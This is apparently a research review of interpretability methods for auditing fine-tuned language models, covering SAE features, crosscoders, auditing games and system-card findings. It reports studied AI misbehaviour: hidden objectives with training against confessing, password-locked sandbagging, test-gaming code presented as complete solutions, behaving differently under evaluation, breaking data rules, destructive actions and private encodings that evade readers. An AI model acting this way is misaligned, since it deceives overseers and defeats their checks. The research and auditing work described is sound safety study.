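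Vetter and colleagues read the labels and picked about 30 candidates per model, including features for jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, and safety-related features that had weakened. About 20% of the candidates induced misalignment when strengthened, and a feature's rank did not predict how well it did so. For comparison, they steered with 50 random features from the same top 200 in each of three models. The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers at each feature's best strength, with incoherence capped at 10%.

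| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The random features had also risen after misaligned training, so the comparison isolates what the labels added. A large change alone barely predicted whether a feature could cause misalignment. Features with suspicious labels were considerably more likely to cause it, but four out of five still did not.

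The successful features seem fairly robust, since three of the four that worked in Llama, and one in Qwen, had already appeared in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, a partial replication of OpenAI's study that selected features differently. But a feature's ability to induce misalignment did not predict its ability to remove it. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to re-align the fine-tuned models consistently across subjects. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning never produced them more than 35% of the time. This shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but not how much it contributed at the strength that fine-tuning gave it.

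Features that change a lot during fine-tuning may still matter as a group. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning, set increasing numbers of the most-changed features to zero, and measured accuracy on a mathematics test. It concludes that fine-tuning mainly affects a small set of features tied to particular capabilities. Setting features to zero tests whether the fine-tuned model depends on them, but the model might have depended on the same features before fine-tuning.

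### Ranking features by attribution

Two members of the OpenAI team later changed how they chose which features to test. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) note that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour, so the true causes may never be tested by steering. Their new method estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer, and it needs only the misaligned model.

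Let L be the model's loss on an answer, which is −log of the probability that the model gives it. If deleting a feature raises L, the feature was making the answer more likely. Let x be the activation at one token of the prompt, x̄ the average activation over many prompts, and Dᵢ the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Replacing the activation's component along Dᵢ with its average changes x by

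v = −[(x − x̄) · Dᵢ] Dᵢ

The exact effect is L(x + v) − L(x), but calculating it for two million features would require two million extra runs. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · v

where ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in x. Substituting v gives the attribution:

δᵢ = −(∇L · Dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · Dᵢ)

One backward pass gives ∇L, and each feature then needs only two dot products. The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature's direction, and the second measures how far the activation along that direction on this prompt is from its average. A feature that nothing later in the model responds to scores zero however strongly it fires, and so does an influential feature at its average value.

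Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δᵢ over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the same average for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, which removes much of what the two answers have in common. They then averaged the difference over many pairs.

The approximation works if the gradient stays nearly constant between the feature's actual value and its average. In the example with a = 1 and b = 4, small changes in b have no effect on y = a + max(0, b − 5), so attribution correctly scores b at 0 and a at 1. But if b is 8 and its average is 0, the slope at b = 8 is 1, so attribution estimates the effect of deleting b as 1 × 8 = 8. Deleting b actually lowers y by only 3, because the slope is zero when b is below 5.

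The opposite error is worse for an auditor. Suppose that y = 1/(1 + exp(−b)), a curve that levels off at 1, and that b is 6 on this input but 0 on average. Deleting b lowers y from 0.998 to 0.5, but the curve is almost flat at 6, so the estimated drop is only 0.015. The feature would rank near the bottom even though the model depends heavily on it. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two values of b, reduces both errors but requires more computation.

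The formula also simplifies by using the activation's component along the feature's direction instead of the strength at which the encoder makes the feature fire. Dictionary directions overlap, so the formula can attribute one feature's effect to another that isn't firing.

### Two case studies and one "provocative" feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied attribution to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts and took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and a separate aligned one.

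To check both lists, they steered the misaligned model away from each feature and the aligned model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both directions, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the rate of misalignment than features on the other list, and their average effect was larger. They also steered with random features as a baseline.

The other case study used a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of answers, attribution again outperformed activation difference in both directions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not find this surprising, since attribution, unlike activation difference, selects features for their estimated effect on the behaviour. They expect the gap to widen after broader fine-tuning, which changes many features for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

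However, the steering check measures whether changing a feature can change the model's output, whereas attribution estimates how much the model's own answer depended on that feature. Deleting each top feature in the misaligned model would have tested that estimate more directly. The method also needs prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, so it would be hard to apply to a behaviour that is extremely rare or occurs every time.

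The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies. It was also the strongest feature for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its top logit-lens tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", it fires most on long, emotional political arguments, and steering with it produces incendiary prose. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

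One explanation is that both kinds of training strengthened a general tendency to be extreme, which appeared differently in each model. Another is that the direction makes any answer more extreme, which might raise both scores without being the main cause of either problem. The high attribution favours the first explanation because it reflects the feature's values in unsteered answers. However, the attribution is a linear estimate, and the post does not report the effect of returning the feature to its average value.

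### Features that look new but are not

A dictionary trained on the original model may have no entry for something that fine-tuning added. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary for both models together. Each feature has a single firing strength fⱼ but two directions, Bⱼ for the base model and Cⱼ for the chat model that developers made from it:

x̂_base = Σ fⱼ Bⱼ + constant

x̂_chat = Σ fⱼ Cⱼ + constant

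If training shrinks Bⱼ to zero and leaves Cⱼ long, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Earlier work took such "chat-only" features to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many of them are artefacts of the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse:

penalty = λ Σ fⱼ (‖Bⱼ‖ + ‖Cⱼ‖)

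One artefact is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and the firing strength is 1. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty shortens each contribution by λ/2 and removes any shorter than that. With λ = 1, the chat direction has length 2.5 and the base direction has length 0. The concept was present in both models, but the crosscoder makes it look new in the chat model.

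The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because sharing a feature doesn't lower the penalty. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty each time it fires at strength 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together also add 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder can therefore represent a concept common to both models as two apparently model-specific features. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with directions that matched exactly.

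To detect both artefacts, they measured how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ Cⱼ − x_base‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They detect shrinkage by repeating the calculation on the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling by repeating it on the reconstructed part.

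In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with the standard penalty, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed these tests. The fix replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on the length of a direction. A concept split into two features also takes up two of the limited places, while a shared feature would take up one. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the tests.

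Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features explain the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of a group of features to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each reply, and the less specific half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half ranked as more chat-specific by the length of its directions did no better than the other half.

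This evidence is about large groups of features, not individual ones. Even the whole dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over full replies, and what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference. Minder and colleagues also cannot distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in different places. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the features that matter in narrow fine-tuning, where the differences are smaller.

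### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor can also compare activations without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences revealed what the fine-tuning was about.

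They translated the differences into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model name the token it represents. One model had come to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and the tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering with the differences produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking started a cake recipe.

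The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the training in 33 model organisms. With five chances to query the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent that could query the models 50 times but could not see their activations did so for 39%.

These figures mostly measure how well the agent identified the subject of the training. For models with emergent misalignment, it could pass by recognising that the data was about medicine, without noticing that the model had become generally malicious. The agent met a stricter grade, which required specific details, for 30% of the model organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without activations.

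The traces might be part of what produces the new behaviour, or a side effect of training on examples that are too much alike. If every example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, Minder, Slocum and colleagues took the average difference δ and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along it with the base model's:

x_new = x_tuned + [δ · (x_base − x_tuned) / ‖δ‖²] δ

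Replacing the component along the direction made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, so the models did use the direction there. On ordinary text, the replacement improved predictions in two models and made them slightly worse in the third, but no more so than replacing the component along comparison directions. One would expect overfitting to produce a constant signal that helps on the training data and hurts elsewhere.

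The researchers also mixed ordinary web documents into a training set of 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding one web document for every ten of these greatly weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting. The mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false fact less well, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep most of what it learned when the trace is largely gone, so failing to find a trace gives an auditor little reason to conclude that the training had no effect.

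Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Tools that find behaviours researchers have planted by narrow fine-tuning may therefore work less well on a commercial model. The traces are still useful, because an auditor who learns from them that a model was trained on risky financial advice knows what to test next.

### Whether the old dictionary fits the new model

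*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out that applying the same dictionary before and after fine-tuning ensures that any change in a feature's firing comes from the model. The approach fails if fine-tuning adds something the dictionary cannot represent.

Prasanth K (2026) argues in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* that this happens with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions with additions of four sizes, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at six layers and used a public dictionary trained on the original model to reconstruct the difference. The relative error ranged from 1.13 to 2.46, which is worse than the error of 1 from returning a vector of zeros. Dictionaries trained on the differences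 had errors 46–86% lower.

A dictionary can fail this test even if it represents both models perfectly, so a failure does not by itself show a serious blind spot. For example, a dictionary for a single number x, with f = max(0, x − 1) and x̂ = f + 1, reproduces every x of 1 or more exactly. If fine-tuning raises x from 5 to 5.4, the dictionary returns 5 and 5.4, and the difference between its outputs is correct. But if an auditor feeds in the difference, 0.4, then f is 0 and the dictionary returns 1, for a relative error of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An SAE's thresholds and constant offset are suited to whole activations, so the auditor should run the SAE on each model's activation first and then subtract the outputs.

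Prasanth K also reports that the new dictionaries' directions barely align with the old ones. The average best match had a cosine similarity of about 0.071. The best of 16,384 random matches in a space of this size would average about 0.067, so the alignment is close to chance. The study instead compares its result with zero, which is the expected value for a single random pair. The weak alignment could mean that fine-tuning uses entirely new directions, or that many entries in the new dictionaries hardly moved from their random starting points. The study did not compare two dictionaries for the same model. Its fine-tuned models also gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so it could not test whether the dictionaries capture new behaviour.

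In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whole activations and found that SAEs trained on base models mostly transfer to the chat versions. They used six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2–3% when the model changed too, so most of the increase came from the change in text.

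Similarity between the two models' activations does not fully explain this. On the 13–17% of tokens where the activations differed most, the dictionaries' reconstructions were still closer to the chat model's activations than the base model's activations were. However, only 10–50% of the features active in either model on those tokens were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in new contexts.

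They tested the idea on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. From the base model's dictionary, they chose the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. They combined each set to approximate a direction known to control refusal, then removed the combined direction from the chat model at every layer. With the features chosen in the chat model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the known direction. With the features chosen in the base model, it fell only to about 70%.

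The old dictionary could therefore describe something the chat model needs to refuse, even though the better combination of features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the known direction. But the auditor has to choose features by their behaviour in the fine-tuned model, because a label based on the text that activates a feature in the base model may no longer describe when that feature fires.

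Galichin and colleagues provide the better evidence on transfer, because they tested complete activations and a real change in behaviour. Their result doesn't rule out missing a rare behaviour, because a dictionary that explains 7% less of the variance in the activations than before could completely miss a change that accounts for 1% of it.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for such changes in the part of the activation that the old features cannot reconstruct. They train one dictionary on several reference models, fit it to the model under audit, and train a second dictionary on what remains. In tests with planted objectives, the relevant feature ranked first in the second dictionary every time. In the one model on which Wu and Che compared all three methods, neither an ordinary SAE nor a crosscoder ranked it first.

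## Evidence from test audits with planted behaviours and from laboratory audits

Researchers use auditing games to test whether examining features leads auditors to the right conclusion about a model as a whole. One group trains a model organism to have a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know the behaviour investigate the model with a fixed set of tools and submit a guess. A judge then compares the guess with the actual behaviour.

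Auditing games have a known right answer, unlike audits of commercial models. But that answer is usually the name of a behaviour, not its cause inside the network, so auditors can win by following up a feature that the model doesn't use.

### Features as a search tool

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model organism, its early training included documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that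 it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Dictionary features can help auditors find such an objective by leading them to the training data. An auditor notes which features fire on the model's odd answers, then reads the training passages on which those features fire most strongly. If the passages describe the biases of reward models, the auditor has mostly identified the objective.

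Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider access to the training data crucial to the earlier successes. They cite a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, who replaced the human teams with auditing agents, which are language models that investigate on their own. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model organism's own data and failed with one trained without the fictional documents. The SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

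Auditors who used it this way would have found the same documents even if the features had made no difference to the model's answers. The teams could win without showing that the features affected those answers, so their success is not evidence that the model used the features.

A feature the model does use may also be of little help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents an SAE trained only on generic text. It revealed features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably improve the agents' success. A chocolate feature may well help to produce chocolate recipes, but finding it doesn't explain why the model adds chocolate.

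### AuditBench

Because a single model organism can't show which tools work in general, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, all from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. They combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

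The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them correctly described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the target's internals. It used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the chat format. SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of target.

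The five tools that used the target's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on models trained on conversations.

SAEs did help with one model that had learned from documents to criticise proposals for regulating AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led it to question the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and other tools did better on it. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and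 in 15 with each of two tools that only prompted the target.

The agents failed, however, to identify the behaviour of a model that cheated on impossible programming problems. The model wrote code that returned the expected answers to particular tests, then presented the code as a complete solution. The SAE revealed features on the right subject, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

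AuditBench scores measure whether an agent named the behaviour, not whether the target model used a feature. The target may not have used the regulation features, since narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject even in activations on unrelated text. These features still helped because they suggested a topic that the agent could test by talking to the target. The programming features may have contributed to the cheating, but the agent could not tell from them what to look for.

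The benchmark also shows how steering can mislead an auditor. One tool steered the target towards honesty and displayed its steered answers beside its normal ones. The steered answers often contained false confessions of misalignment. The agents pursued these leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

### Suspicious features in models that underperform

False alarms matter more when some of the models under audit are innocent, as in the game at the UK AI Security Institute described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during an evaluation. Two of the models deliberately did badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

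After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled the three models that were not sandbagging as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, in which it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that task, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

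The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when Taylor and colleagues already knew which models were sandbagging, they applied a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak. The strongest features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features appeared more often in the sandbaggers than in the original Llama model, whose top features mostly concerned the task.

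Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" over whether this evidence would have helped the blue team. One feature, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", seemed promising because it fired more in Cedar during evaluations than during ordinary chat, and this difference was larger than in the original model or in Cedar with the password. But the feature was not among Cedar's strongest, and its strength corresponded only weakly to the amount of sandbagging.

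The comparison also depended on adjusting for the feature's activity in each model during ordinary chat, which was about one unit weaker in Cedar than in the original. Suppose the feature averages 3 during evaluations in both models, but during chat it averages 2 in Cedar and 3 in the original. It then rises by 1 from chat to evaluations in Cedar and by 0 in the original, so it looks like a sign of sandbagging even though its value during evaluations is the same in both models.

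The original Llama model would also have looked suspicious. Its strongest feature during evaluations had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model did not explicitly refuse anything. An auditor who saw this in an unknown model might have accused it of sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues left causal tests for future work. They suggested deleting the suspicious features or steering with them, then checking whether performance changes. If deleting a feature raised Cedar's score towards its score with the password, that would be evidence that the sandbagging depended on the feature. The password would also allow an interchange at natural values, because auditors could run the same question with and without sandbagging and swap the feature's value between the two runs.

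Either test would need a control, because disrupting a model can improve its score even when it is not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights and divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. A small improvement after deleting a feature would therefore not show that the feature had caused the sandbagging.

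### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that models show without special training. *Would This Change Your Answer?*, from August 2026, judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model would do if the prompt changed.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names had caused the errors, and an auditor who understood this could have predicted the effect of renaming them.

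Karvonen and colleagues used an automated pipeline to find unexpected behaviours and test possible causes by editing the prompts. They turned the results into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it was also allowed up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims.

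| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 when the target was Qwen3-8B, or when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more tool calls or more token positions.

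The tools' outputs almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they usually didn't show how the two were related. When Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three (0.6%). Vaguer hints were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

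One misleading description concerned the streaming site Twitch. A user asked what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor attributed the choice to his fame. But "xqc" was also the default value for another tool listed in the prompt, and replacing that default with "testchannel_abc123" eliminated the behaviour. Gemma had evidently taken the name from the prompt. Fame could still have contributed, since the replacement name was not famous, but the predictor was wrong to conclude that the default didn't matter.

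The study tests the causal role of something in the prompt, not of a feature. An SAE could therefore have revealed features that the model uses and still been unhelpful, because it did not reveal what would change the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded deletion, steering and interchange, because these interventions come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Their results are therefore evidence against explaining behaviour from readings alone, but not against following those readings with causal tests.

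They suggest that the tools did better in some earlier games because narrow fine-tuning introduces concepts that are absent from the prompt and therefore stand out. Something in the prompt often causes a natural behaviour, and a tool that reports that cause along with everything else in the prompt gives the auditor little help.

### Features in Anthropic's system cards

Developers also have to audit models whose hidden behaviours, if any, are unknown. Anthropic's September 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examines whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model became more aware of evaluations during its later training, and that features related to evaluation fired more often.

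Anthropic steered the model away from several of these features, and from directions obtained by contrasting pairs of prompts. This consistently made the model mention tests less often, but the effect on misconduct depended on the scenario. In one set of scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, suppressing some directions increased misconduct, though not above the earlier Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. Misconduct rose from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

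The card also reports that, in automated audits based on 50 prompts, suppressing a feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one case, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The strongest effects of suppression were significantly larger than those of perturbing random dictionary features at the same strength, so general disruption is unlikely to explain them.

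The control does not show whether the feature's natural values restrain the model. Anthropic addresses this question separately, reporting that the feature fired more strongly on the tempting scenarios as training progressed and that suppressing it made misconduct more common. Anthropic concludes that the feature's increase was probably partly responsible for the improvement in behaviour. This inference from association and control is reasonable, but swapping the feature's values between suspicious and ordinary versions of the same prompt would test it more directly.

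Anthropic also checked whether the features' natural values predicted behaviour, using 1,000 responses by an earlier version of the model to 100 tempting prompts. Among responses that did not mention being tested, four features together predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Anthropic estimates that they explain a small but nonzero part of the variation between responses. This evidence is correlational, but such a weak relationship makes it less likely that these features, at their natural values, account for most of the model's good behaviour.

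Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows that a model can represent a distinction without acting on it much. The card reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

The system cards also cite features as evidence of what a model was representing during misconduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early version of the model that discovered and exploited what it called a "sneaky" trick with a file-monitoring tool. Features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware triggers were active as it did so. Their activity alone doesn't show that they contributed to the model's decision.

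The same applies to broader claims about awareness. According to the card summary reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive. This awareness might encourage the actions, discourage them or have no effect on them.

### Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

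A natural language autoencoder saves the auditor from having to interpret a list of features. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, one language model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation x into a short text. Another, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into a vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error:

error = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

V and R both start as copies of the model under audit, although R keeps only the layers up to the one that produced x. The researchers first train them on summaries written by another model, because otherwise V produces nonsense. After full training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. But the error measures only whether R can recover the activation, so V is not necessarily penalised for false statements in its text.

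The descriptions helped to explain an odd result in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user. Attribution to SAE features, a separate method, indicated that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's output.

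Auditors can also use descriptions in causal tests. They edit a description, run both versions through R, and steer the model with the difference between the two vectors. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even one. The researchers then replaced references to reward in the descriptions with references to penalty. Steering with the resulting vector at a single token produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector.

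This is evidence of control, and the random vector makes general disruption a less likely explanation. However, the researchers scaled the vector to adjust its strength, so they did not test it at natural values. The original behaviour also depended on details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### When a plausible description is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could most easily check the descriptions' claims about the text that the model had read. False claims were common, and remained roughly as common throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be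 true. The researchers could not check claims about the model's thoughts this way.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether good reconstruction depends on the details in a description. The test changes one claim c in a description z to a false alternative, which gives z′, and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

grounding(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

A public natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B had a reconstruction score (r) of 0.84 on web text, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Changing a specific claim in a description lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims tested. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. The score therefore depended mainly on the general subject of the description.

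The true share of claims that reflect the activation may be higher than 2.1%, because the method is not very sensitive. A related test detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to contain. Even so, a high reconstruction score is no reason to trust a particular detail.

Dingeto also found a more serious problem in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. V and R developed private codes, in which V used false statements to convey information that only R could interpret. Changing one of these false statements made reconstruction worse, but a separately trained reconstructor depended on them much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own models by paraphrasing, translating and reordering the descriptions. Reconstruction changed little, so they found little evidence of private codes.

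The descriptions can still be useful for detecting a general state when some of their details are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description expressed this belief. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

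The measure also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. These results support the claim that the descriptions track the model's belief, but they don't show that the belief affected its responses. The researchers also warn against reading the percentages as the strength of that belief.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could also discover the objective of the model organism built to please reward models without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study, although it was absent from the text used to train the autoencoder. But the autoencoder had started as a copy of the model organism, so it already contained some information about the study. The results also depended on the layer, since descriptions from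 a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the descriptions help an auditor explain a particular behaviour. They took four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and gave older Claude models an account of each behaviour without its cause. The models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. The descriptions may still help an auditor choose between hypotheses, but the prediction experiments showed no such benefit.

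According to Lindsey, by December 2026 Anthropic was starting to base production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but his team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

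## What an audit should have to show before it says a feature is used

In 2026, three groups of researchers published proposals for how to draw conclusions about what a model does from experiments on its internals. None deals specifically with audits of fine-tuned models, but auditors face the same problem when they infer from a feature firing that the model used it.

### Matching the words to the evidence

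*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The levels cover which things occur together, what happens when somebody intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at the next.

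In the running example of refusal, a successful probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer. If changing the layer's activations makes the model refuse more often, researchers can claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but they can't call the layer "the" refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network might have the same effect.

The scheme is too coarse for auditors in one respect. It puts steering a feature to several times its natural maximum on the same level as swapping in a value from another prompt, the second, because both are interventions. Only the swap tests values that the model itself produces. Che and Li fill this gap by distinguishing between control, sufficiency and use.

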